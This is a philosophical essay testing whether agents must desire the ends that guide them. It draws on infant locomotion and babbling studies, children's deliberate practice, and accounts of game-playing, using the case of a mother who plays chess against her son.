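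*Development (of Walking)* (Adolph, Hoch and Cole, 2018) reports that only about 40 per cent of infants' bouts of walking go to a destination, though researchers used to assume that infants walk to get to things. In most of the other bouts, the infant steps in place or stops in the middle of the room, with no recognisable destination within arm's reach. Between 30 and 50 per cent of bouts last only one to three steps. Adolph and colleagues conclude that infants "do not set out to accumulate locomotor experience" but gain it as a by-product of many separate bouts, each with its own motive, such as play.

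In *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018) tested how much destinations matter to infants' walking. They put 15-month-olds either in a room with a stroller, a ball and other toys meant to encourage walking, or in a room with no toys. Caregivers were present but didn't interact with the infants. Most bouts of walking in the first room involved toys, yet the infants in the room without toys walked just as much.

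Where a bout stops is imperfect evidence of where the infant was going. An infant who sets off for a ball and loses interest will stop in the middle of the floor, and an infant wandering about a small room will sometimes stop beside a toy by chance. The empty room partly solves this, since it has no ball to set off for. But infants who walk equally far may still have different ends, since one may be chasing a ball while the other is just wandering.

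Toys can also affect how much infants walk. Hoch, Hospodar and colleagues (2024), in *Variations in Infants' Physical and Social Environments Shape Spontaneous Locomotion*, watched 40 infants aged 12 to 22 months for about eight minutes in each of four conditions. The infants moved more when they had strollers, balls and brooms than when they had xylophones and shape sorters. Thurman and Corbetta (2019), in *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress*, cite earlier research suggesting that walkers are more deliberate than crawlers and will go farther for a toy. That finding is compatible with the 40 per cent figure, because walkers could go to things more often than crawlers and still go nowhere in particular in most of their bouts.

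### Babbling and talk in the crib

Babbling seems to be practice for speech. In the second half of their first year, most hearing infants start to produce well-formed syllables such as "ba", often in long strings. Oller and Eilers reported in 1988 that hearing infants established such syllables within their first ten months, while deaf infants did not. Infants therefore seem to adjust their sounds by ear. But a deaf infant hears neither itself nor other people, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of hearing matters more.

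Adults' responses also shape babbling. Goldstein, King and West (2003) asked mothers of infants about eight months old to smile, move closer and touch them on cue. For half of the infants, the cue came immediately after they made a sound. The others got the same amount of attention at times that didn't depend on their sounds. The infants in the first group began to make more speech-like sounds, although smiles and touches gave them no speech to copy.

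In a 2009 experiment by Goldstein, Schwade and Bornstein, five-month-olds made more sounds when an adult who had been responding to them stopped. This suggests that getting a response guides some of an infant's sounds, and the infant probably wants the response. Its speech would then improve because more speech-like sounds get better responses, without improvement being an end that guides the infant's sounds.

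Infants also babble when alone, as Adolph and colleagues point out, so they can't always be seeking a response. They may enjoy the sound itself. In *Motor Development*, Adolph and Hospodar describe infants who kick one leg, both together or each in turn, depending on which pattern makes a mobile above them jiggle. An infant who wants to make a mobile move may also want to make a sound again.

The linguist Ruth Weir recorded her son Anthony at 28 to 30 months as he talked to himself in his crib before falling asleep, with nobody there to answer or praise him. In *Language in the Crib* (1962), she describes how he ran through sentences that differed by one word, asking what colour a blanket was, then a mop, then a glass. He also corrected himself, repeating "berries" after mispronouncing it.

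Anthony's corrections are better evidence of guidance than his repetitions. A child who enjoyed the rhythm might repeat the same sentences, but would have less reason to go back and correct a word. So getting the word right is a plausible end of the correction. He probably wanted to get it right, which doesn't require wanting to speak better next year. Weir studied only one child, and another child's talk suggests a different purpose. In *Narratives from the Crib* (1989), Katherine Nelson and her colleagues analysed recordings of a girl called Emily between 21 and 36 months. When alone, Emily often talked through what had happened that day or what would happen the next.

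### Practising for a test

Older children do practise because they want to improve. *Understanding Deliberate Practice in Preschool-Aged Children* (Davis, Cullen and Suddendorf, 2016) found that children come to understand late in the preschool years that practising now will help them later, with five-year-olds generally doing better than four-year-olds.

Brinums, Imuta and Suddendorf (2018) told children aged four to seven that they would be tested on one of three games, then let them play with all three. Six- and seven-year-olds tended to spend more time on the tested game and could explain why practising was useful. Four-year-olds generally did neither, and five-year-olds fell in between.

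The experimenters chose which game to test, so children who were just playing their favourite would not have chosen it consistently. If the same children switched games when the experimenters changed the test, we would have strong evidence that doing well in the test guided their practice. But these children want to do better, even if only as a means to a prize, so they are not counterexamples to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity.

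These results don't show that younger children are indifferent to success. A two-year-old who keeps turning a block until it fits through a hole seems to want it to go in. She can want this without any idea that she will be better at it tomorrow. A four-year-old who doesn't prepare for a test may still want to do well in it, but not realise that practice would help.

### An infant crosses the room

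When an infant totters from a chair to a table, the agent is the whole infant, and we have to judge this one trip separately from the months of walking.

According to Adolph and colleagues, infants who come to a narrow bridge first glance at it, then slow down, shorten their steps and feel the surface with their feet. If walking seems impossible, they try other ways across. These adjustments help them stay upright and reach the other side, and we can observe the adjustments without knowing what the infants want.

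If improvement guided the months of walking, we would expect infants to change what they practise as they get better. But Adolph and colleagues report that short bouts, curved paths and sideways or backward steps are just as common in experienced walkers as in new ones. Infants also practise everything at once instead of mastering simple movements before complex ones. This is evidence against improvement as the end, but it isn't conclusive, because an infant could make its turns harder without changing how many of its paths curve.

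On several accounts of function, the walking can still be *for* improvement. If selection favoured infants who moved about a lot because they became better walkers, as Groos's theory suggests, improvement is a selected-effect function of their walking. It is also an organisational function if walking better helps to maintain the child or its web of habits. On Cummins's account, improvement is a function of the walking if we choose to explain how children become skilful. Learning within the infant's own life suggests a more immediate function. The infant keeps a way of stepping because it stayed upright when it stepped that way, so the function of stepping that way is to keep the infant upright. None of these accounts shows that improvement guides the walking.

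An infant may want different things in different bouts of walking. An infant that walks to its mother probably wants to reach her, and we could have her move to test whether the goal of reaching her guides its walk. An infant that pushes a rattling cart may want to hear the rattle again. If the cart falls silent and the infant starts shaking it, its end was probably the sound. An infant that sets off across an empty floor may just want to move.

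An experiment described by Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda suggests that some infants want to walk even when another way of moving would serve them better. Experimenters put new walkers at the top of a steep slope in a crawling position. A few weeks earlier, as experienced crawlers, these infants had slid down such slopes safely. About half the time, they now stood up, walked over the edge and fell, and an experimenter caught them. Wanting to reach the bottom doesn't explain why they stood up, since they could have slid. But they may also have thought they could walk down, because new walkers judge slopes poorly and stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope in 75 per cent of trials.

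An infant that wants to walk presumably also wants to avoid falling, which is part of walking well. It corrects its movements to achieve this immediate end, and after months of corrections it walks skilfully. The infant can therefore want to walk well *now* without wanting to become skilful later. Even if it has seen skilled walking many times, it may not represent or value its own future skill.

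So we can probably find a desire that matches whatever guides each bout of practice. We can't find a desire to improve, but we also have no good evidence that improvement guides the infant's activity. The infant is therefore not a counterexample to the desire requirement, or to the narrower requirement for intentional action.

### End or by-product

Adolph and Hospodar say infants can't know that practice will make them better walkers, but "behave as though they do". They point out that most bouts of walking don't end at a recognisable person, place or thing. But we would expect the same of an infant who simply likes to move, so this finding doesn't favour improvement as the end that guides their walking.

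Infants' varied paths are good for learning, but this doesn't show that infants choose them in order to learn. In *Variety Wins*, researchers used soccer-playing robots to study how best to learn to walk. Adolph and colleagues report that simulated robots trained on infant-like paths perform better in new settings. The researchers supplied the paths, so the robots benefited without choosing them in order to improve. An infant could benefit in the same way from paths that it chose for fun.

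Walking also has benefits that hardly anyone would call its end. Oudgenoeg-Paz, Volman and Leseman (2016), in *First Steps into Language?*, filmed 31 Dutch children at 20 months as they played with a hoop, a large foam dice and a tunnel. Those who explored more while moving about had a better command of spatial language at 43 months. But a toddler doesn't crawl through a tunnel to learn the word "through". To treat better walking differently from better use of prepositions, we need a reason beyond the fact that walking leads to better walking.

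The by-product explanation therefore fits the evidence better, but researchers could test it more directly. The table gives four observations that would help.

| Situation | If improvement guides the walking | If improvement is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| The infant has mastered a flat floor but not a soft mat | It chooses the mat, then moves on when it has mastered that too | It goes wherever the toys, people or new sights are |
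| The infant falls on a sharp turn | It goes back and tries similar turns | It carries on from where it fell |
| Experimenters keep changing the weights in its shoes, so that it can't learn to walk well in them | It gives up sooner or looks for a different way to practise | It walks about as much as infants whose weights stay the same |
| Separate exercises have already improved its walking | It spends less time on what it can now do | It walks as much as before, or more |

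The first observation needs a control, because the mat may attract infants simply by being new. Researchers could add an equally new surface that shifts unpredictably, so that infants can't get better at walking on it. If the infants choose the mat over this surface, and leave the mat when they stop improving, novelty alone won't explain their behavior. On the last observation, Adolph, Cole and colleagues found that infants walk farther and take more steps as their walking improves. A pianist who has mastered four bars, by contrast, usually moves on. But the infants' extra steps may include practice of something new, since a better walker can attempt more things.

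An infant could do everything in the middle column and still not want to improve. Its interest might rise when it is getting better at something and fade when it has mastered the task or can't make progress. In a 2012 study of infants aged seven and eight months, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin found that they were most likely to look away from events that were either very predictable or very surprising. The study measured looking, but interest in walking might work similarly. Such an infant would keep moving on to whatever it could learn next, wanting at each moment only to do what interested it. It would head toward greater skill without representing greater skill, much as a bacterium heads toward sugar by swimming for longer when the concentration is rising.

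This would be a counterexample to the claim that guidance requires full desire. A defender could reply that the infant's interest *is* a desire to improve. To test this, we could give the infant a toy that secretly becomes easier to use, so that the infant succeeds more often without becoming more skilled. If the infant played with this toy as eagerly as with one it was learning to use, its interest would depend on increasing success, whether or not its skill improved. The defender would then have to call that interest a desire for success. But the opponent would also have a problem, because increasing success would be a better candidate than skill for the end that guides the infant's practice.

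## Judging a case: games

A chess player knows what checkmate is, whereas an infant may have no idea of the skill it is acquiring. The player also chooses her moves deliberately, so if she pursues checkmate without desiring it, she is a counterexample even to the narrower claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its intentional actions.

A mother plays chess with her son. She tries hard to win, because he notices when she goes easy on him and she finds half-hearted games dull. But she is content to lose. When he beats her, she sets up the pieces again as cheerfully as if she had won. She seems to pursue an end that she doesn't want.

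### What it is to play a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined game-playing in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In the short form of his definition, to play a game is to attempt voluntarily to overcome unnecessary obstacles. The full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates well:

1. **A goal that we can describe apart from the rules.** The golfer tries to get a ball into a hole.
2. **Permitted means.** She hits the ball with a club.
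3. **Rules that forbid easier means.** She may not carry the ball to the hole and drop it in.
4. **Acceptance of the rules for the sake of the activity.** She puts up with these restrictions because without them she couldn't play golf.

Chess fits the first part less well, because we can't say what checkmate is without knowing how the pieces move. But we can describe the final position without supposing that anyone played to reach it, and a child could set it up.

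Golfers needn't be counterexamples to the desire requirement, even though hardly anyone cares whether a ball is in a hole. Nguyen, in *Games and the art of agency*, makes a similar point about how little people care where the ball ends up in basketball. A player who valued getting the ball through the hoop for its own sake could come back after hours with a ladder. Likewise, if a golfer's end were just to have the ball in the hole, she would carry it there. The end that guides her is to get it there by permitted means, and she may want that very much.

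Suits's definition explains why players accept the rules, but it doesn't settle whether they want to win. It also doesn't require them to play for the game's own sake. Reimer (2024) points out in *Play as an Autotelic Activity* that Suits rejected that requirement, and that a person can play a game to earn money or become famous.

### Playing to win and playing to struggle

Nguyen distinguishes achievement play from striving play. An achievement player plays for the sake of winning, or for something that follows from winning. A striving player takes on an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle. Either kind of play can be for its own sake or for a further benefit. An achievement player at poker may want to win for its own sake or for the money, and a striving runner may race because she enjoys the effort or because it keeps her healthy. Someone can also play for both the winning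 and the struggle.

Nguyen's example is racquetball with his wife. They play for health and enjoyment, and he tries to win every game. If a professional offered free lessons to him alone, Nguyen thinks an achievement player should accept, but he could reasonably refuse because the lessons would make the games one-sided and spoil them. This shows that winning isn't his main interest, but he might still have some lasting interest in winning that is outweighed by his interest in good games.

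Nguyen has a stronger argument from what he calls stupid games. In Bag On Your Head, the players put paper bags over their heads and stumble about trying to pull off one another's bags. Anyone who loses a bag is out. The last player left has won but doesn't know it, and the others try not to laugh while she gropes around an empty room. In Twister, players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and the funniest moment is when they all collapse. Set out in steps, the argument is:

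1. A stupid game is fun only if the players really try to succeed.
2. The most fun part of the game is failing.
3. So someone who plays for this fun must really try to succeed, although success isn't what she is playing for.
4. People do play such games for this fun.
5. So people can really try to succeed for the sake of the activity and not for the sake of success.

Nguyen adds that achievement players can't properly play stupid games. This seems too strong, since a child who badly wants to win at Twister may still laugh when she falls over. But the conclusion still follows as long as some people who play for the fun of failing try sincerely to succeed, and many party guests seem to do this.

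An opponent of the desire requirement can use the argument only by adding that a person who plays for the fun of failing doesn't desire to succeed. Nguyen doesn't add this, and he assumes, at least for his purposes, that having an end and desiring it are close enough to treat together. The Twister player's laughter doesn't show that she lacks the desire to succeed, because she could want to stay up until the moment she falls and then enjoy having fallen.

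### Whether checkmate guides the mother's moves

When her son blocks one attack, the mother prepares another. She would do the same if her end were a long and interesting struggle rather than winning, so we need a situation in which the two ends require different moves.

Nguyen describes a ten-year-old boy who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoying it enormously. Whenever the father was about to lose, the boy gave him money to keep the game going. Bankrupting his father did not guide the boy's play, since he kept putting it off. If the mother sees a checkmate in two moves and plays it, even though this ends a game she is enjoying, then checkmate guides her. If she passes it up to give her son another half hour of fun, checkmate doesn't guide her, and she is no longer a candidate counterexample.

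Suppose she plays the checkmate. We still need to know whether it has any value for her while she is playing. Outcome devaluation is less useful here than it is with rats. If her son says that he will give up chess after another loss, she will probably stop trying to win. But she would do the same if winning had meant nothing to her before, because winning would now be something to avoid.

We learn more from how she reacts when an event prolongs the struggle but makes a win less likely, or the reverse, than from her good humour after the game. Suppose she has a winning position and carelessly loses her queen. The game is now even and will last another hour. Or suppose her son misreads the board and resigns when he could have fought on, which gives her the win but ends the struggle early.

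### A brief but real desire to win

Nguyen answers that the mother really wants to win, but only while she plays. He calls such an end disposable. Friends who open a new board game may learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins. They have no interest in green tokens before the game, may care a lot about them during it, and lose interest afterwards. An achievement player also drops his interest in the tokens but keeps a lasting interest in winning games, whereas a striving player takes up and drops the interest in winning itself.

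Nguyen argues that the player must also put her larger purpose out of mind. If she kept thinking that she wanted to win only for the sake of the struggle, she would have to worry about winning too soon as well as about losing. She might avoid a devastating move because it would make the rest of the game easy. She then couldn't become absorbed in the desperate struggle she wanted from the game. Nguyen therefore describes her as setting up a temporary agency inside her lasting one. Within the temporary agency, she cares about winning, while her lasting concerns stay in the background and can interrupt, for example if a fire alarm goes off.

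We can accept the temporary desire without accepting two layers of agency. A person absorbed in cooking forgets for a while why she invited her guests, and nobody concludes that she contains a second agent. A desire can be brief and still meet the desire requirement. If the mother groans when she loses her queen, even though the game is now likely to be better, we have good evidence that she wanted to win, even if she is cheerful ten minutes after the game.

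One objection is that nobody can acquire a desire in this way. Elijah Millgram imagines a car salesman who would sell more cars if he wanted silly extras such as moon-roofs, so he takes a pill to make him want them. Later he loses his job, and his employer offers him a discount on a car with all the extras. Millgram thinks he won't pay for a moon-roof, because he will remember that he took the pill to sell more cars, not because moon-roofs are worth having. Since the supposed desire gives him no reason to buy one, Millgram concludes that it was never a real desire.

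Nguyen replies by distinguishing three kinds of reason for wanting something. The thing itself may be desirable, it may be useful to *have* the desire, or it may be useful to *act* on the desire. The salesman needs only to be enthusiastic, so he has no reason to buy a moon-roof. The mother can have her struggle only if her desire to win leads her to look for winning moves, so her reason for taking on the desire is also a reason to act on it.

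Baron-Schmitt raises a related objection in *Who cares about winning?*. Suppose a billionaire promises you a fortune if you come to care deeply about having a prime number of blades of grass in your lawn. You might have good reason to *make* yourself care, perhaps with a pill, but the money couldn't be your reason for caring about the number. Similarly, a chess player's reason for caring about winning can't be that caring makes the game more fun. Baron-Schmitt adds that ordinary players have no pill, so it is unclear how they could make themselves care so quickly.

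This may show that the mother has no good reason to want to win, but the desire requirement is about whether she has the desire, not whether it is reasonable. She also may not need a special technique. People who start answering an opponent's threats often find that they want to win, even if they didn't plan to.

### A desire only for the struggle

An opponent of the requirement would rather say that the mother wants the struggle and merely treats winning as her end. Reimer's account of play seems to support this. He compares a game to baking a cake for pleasure. The baker breaks the eggs and mixes the batter in order to have a baked cake, but she doesn't bake in order to have one. Likewise, someone who plays for the sake of playing makes each move in order to win, but she doesn't play in order to win. If she loses, she can still have done what she set out to do, whereas someone who plays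 only for prize money has failed altogether if he loses.

This explains why the mother is content to lose, but it doesn't show that she had no desire to win. Reimer allows that someone who plays a game for its own sake may be disappointed to lose. She could want to win while she plays, even if winning isn't her reason for playing.

Baron-Schmitt comes closer to what the opponent needs. In his main example, Ginger plays chess against Milo with nothing at stake. She concentrates, calculates and sweats, but a few hours later she neither remembers nor minds who won. Baron-Schmitt accepts that checkmate is one of her ends, because she is trying to achieve it, but he denies that she cares about it. She doesn't believe that winning matters, and her apparent concern disappears too easily. A headline on her phone could end it mid-game.

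However, caring in his sense requires more than desiring does. He himself says that an account of caring has to distinguish it from intending and wanting. Caring may have to be stable and involve a belief that the outcome matters, but a desire need not. A man can have a sudden craving for crisps, believe that it doesn't matter whether he gets any, and forget the craving when the telephone rings. Ginger could want to win in the same way.

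The opponent would do better to change the example slightly. One evening the mother is tired and plays only because she promised her son a proper game. She looks for checkmate as carefully as ever, but she feels nothing when an attack fails or when she loses her queen. If he resigned by mistake, she would be no more pleased than if he had beaten her. Trying to win is enough to keep her promise, so her wish to keep it gives her no reason to want the checkmate itself. A desire that matches the end is much harder to find in this case.

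A defender can reply that the tired mother must still rank checkmating her son above his checkmating her, since otherwise she couldn't choose between moves. If ranking an outcome higher is enough to give it a value, she has a full desire for checkmate. Ranking was enough for R-Max, the learning system that chooses by looking up rewards in a table. But any agent that plans its way to an outcome has to rank that outcome above some others, so this reply makes the requirement almost impossible to refute for agents that plan, much as the thin sense of "desire" does for agents in general. If giving an outcome a value requires more than ranking it, such as being at all glad to get it, then the mother pursues an end she doesn't fully desire.

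Her case would then refute the requirement for intentional action too. But it wouldn't refute the weaker claim that an agent must desire either the end or the activity, because she does want to give her son a proper game.

### An imagined counterpart of desire

Perhaps the absorbed player is in a state that resembles desire but belongs to make-believe. Tyler Doggett and Andy Egan, in *Wanting Things You Don't Want* (2007), call such a state i-desire and argue that we need to recognise it to explain how people behave when they pretend and how they respond emotionally to what they imagine. In their example, you pretend to be a bank robber, pointing your finger like a gun at the person playing the teller and announcing a robbery. You don't believe you are a robber, and you presumably don't want to rob anyone. An i-desire to rob the bank would explain what you do.

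Kendall Walton, in *"It's Only a Game!"* (2015), extends make-believe to competitive games, including chess. Baron-Schmitt develops this idea without relying on i-desires. He suggests that Ginger imagines that winning matters, that this makes her feel something like caring, and that she then imagines the feeling is real concern. In hot potato, children pretend that the ball will burn them, which gives them a reason to get rid of it, whereas chess players pretend only that checkmate is important, with no story about why. As evidence of this pretence, Baron-Schmitt points out that an opponent can spoil the game by remarking that the result doesn't matter.

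The remark might equally spoil the game by weakening a real desire. If a friend says a film isn't worth seeing, you may stop wanting to see it, but you weren't pretending to want to see it before.

Nguyen objects that make-believe ends don't guide what people really do. Children who pretend that tree stumps are bears run through the forest in mock terror. If the aim of escaping the stumps guided them, they would leave the forest, but they run toward more stumps because they want to go on being frightened. The mother, by contrast, makes moves that lead to a real checkmate. Even if she imagines herself as a general, she doesn't have to imagine the position on the board.

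The i-desire theorist can answer that an i-desire may guide real behaviour, as it does when the pretend robber points his finger. But defenders of i-desires usually say that i-desires combine with imaginings roughly as desires combine with beliefs. The robber's i-desire for money combines with his imagining that his finger is a gun. The mother's interest in checkmate combines instead with her beliefs about where the pieces are and what her son will do, so in this respect it behaves like an ordinary desire.

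Amy Kind, in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Desire* (2011), rejects i-desires. She argues that our account of the mind doesn't need them and that they misdescribe what people do when they pretend. Even if she is wrong about bank robbers, the case for i-desires in chess is weak, because the player's state represents a real outcome, guides real choices through her beliefs, and makes her glad or sorry as her chances change. The state lasts only as long as the game, but so would a brief desire to win.

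### Winning as a means

The mother's *wanting* to win makes the game exciting, and so does her *trying* to win. Winning itself doesn't make it exciting, but ends the struggle, as losing would. So the requirement can't be defended by saying that she wants to win as a means to a good game. The game would be dull if she didn't want to win, but this shows only that wanting to win is a means to a good game, not that winning is.

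If a striving player wanted to win only as a means to the struggle, she should be pleased when she loses her queen and the game becomes closer. She should also put off checkmate when she can, like the boy with the Monopoly money. An achievement player may well want to win as a means, for instance to get a prize, but a striving player doesn't.

This answer may be tempting because of how people behave when they want something merely as a means. *theorizing about desire* (2008) gives the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw to escape with. If he gets out without one, he won't be at all frustrated that he never had it. The mother who enjoyed her game but lost seems equally untroubled. But her desire to win may simply have ended with the game, which would also explain her reaction.

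The table shows what each answer predicts if the mother throws away a winning position and the game goes on for another hour.

| What the mother wants | Her reaction to losing her queen | Effect on the desire requirement |
|---|---|---|
| To win, but only during the game | Dismay that fades when the game ends | None, because she desires her end while she pursues it |
| Only the struggle | Indifference, or pleasure at a closer game | A counterexample if checkmate still guides her moves and ranking it higher isn't enough for desire |
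| To win, in imagination | Something that feels like dismay | A counterexample only if the imagined state isn't really a desire |
| To win, as a means to the struggle | Pleasure that the struggle will last longer | None, but winning isn't a means to the struggle |

Dismay fits the first and third answers equally well, so it doesn't favor either. The first is preferable because the mother's state works with her beliefs about the board. If she reacts with indifference but still looks for checkmate, the second answer fits best.

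### Motives that change during the game

So far the mother has had one settled attitude throughout the game. Camp (2023), in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, doubts that many players are like this. She first argues that Nguyen hasn't defeated the view that striving players merely pretend to want to win. He and the pretence theorist agree about what the player does and feels, and that she has no lasting interest in winning. They disagree about whether her goal of winning is real but temporary, as Nguyen thinks, or only pretended. The pretence theorist can even claim the simpler theory, because it doesn't require a second agent inside the first.

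Camp nevertheless advises Nguyen to keep the temporary but real goal. She objects that both sides assume a striving player's motives are isolated from the rest of her life. In Camp's experience, even skilled and engaged players pay attention to how the others feel, and this affects which moves attract them. She dislikes Monopoly because her ruthlessness in the game reveals something about her real character. She also suggests that some players who seem wholly absorbed in striving may have slipped into achievement play.

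Camp relies mostly on her own experience, so it is hard to know how common such mixtures are. But her criticism means that, in judging the mother, we need to compare what guides her with what she wants at the same moment. At the tenth move she may want only a good game, but at the thirtieth, after her son has made a smug remark, she may want very much to beat him. A description of her attitude to the whole game can therefore be true of one stage and false of another. If players often slip into achievement play, then in many apparent counterexamples the player will turn out to have wanted to win.

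Camp also quotes Walton's suggestion that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about whether a person is pretending. If so, a case that depends on whether someone is pretending can't refute or support the requirement.

### Ends that players want but do not value

In *Games and the Disguise of the Good*, Ridge and Nguyen use striving play to argue against a version of the guise of the good on which a rational agent desires or intends only what she regards as good. They argue that a striving player adopts an end because pursuing it makes a worthwhile activity possible, not because she values the end. In a stupid game she may even value her failure. So she pursues an end she doesn't regard as good.

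They claim only that this conflicts with some formulations of the guise of the good. A defender could instead hold that an agent must see some good in *pursuing* her end. The Twister player meets this condition, since she thinks trying to stay up is fun.

Judging that something is good is different from desiring it, so their argument is not an argument against the desire requirement, although both concern an end to which the player seems indifferent. A smoker can crave a cigarette that she thinks worthless, and a man can think that exercise would be good for him without wanting to do any. Even someone with a full desire for an outcome need not endorse, on reflection, the value she gives it. The mother can therefore want to win while thinking that it doesn't matter at all who wins.

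If striving players *desire* to win without regarding winning as good, they refute the strong guise of the good but satisfy the desire requirement. They could refute both only if they intended to win without desiring it. The absorbed mother seems to be a case of the first kind, and the tired mother may be a case of the second.

Some philosophers would say that winning does have value. Morgan (2026), in *What Fictionalists Get Wrong About the Value of Winning*, argues that victory in a demanding sport is a significant human achievement, so players and fans don't need to pretend in order to care about it. He also thinks that few fans care intensely during a match and not at all afterwards. But he sets aside simple children's games and games of chance, so his argument doesn't show that there is value in being the last person with a bag on her head. Even where winning is an achievement, this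 may not be what attracts the players. *Games and the Good Life* holds that people typically don't play games for the sake of achievement as such.

### Ends fixed by the rules

The rules of chess make checkmate the goal of the game, whatever the mother wants. This suggests that we could find the end of her moves in the rules, or in the history of the practice, without asking about her state of mind.

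Accounts of function apply to moves in a game. Players have copied castling, which moves the king toward a corner and a rook to the king's other side, partly because it has often kept kings safe. Protecting the king is therefore a selected-effect function of castling. When a beginner castles because her teacher told her to, her move has that function even if she doesn't know what the move is for.

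But if she castles straight into an attack, just as she would have castled in any other position, the safety of her king doesn't guide her. Her lack of interest in it is then not a counterexample to the claim that an agent must desire the end that guides its activity, and neither is a kitten's lack of interest in hunting skill.

The same is true of checkmate. Suppose the mother secretly decides to lose. She still makes legal moves in a game whose goal is checkmate, and she may open with a sequence that players have copied because it wins. But she now looks for ways to expose her king. The end that guides her has changed, though the rules and the history of the opening have not. As Reimer says, the rules determine what counts as a move in the game, not why a player takes part.

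The rules do set a standard of success that doesn't depend on her feelings. When her son checkmates her, she has lost, however content she is. We also know from the rules which position to watch for when we test what guides her.
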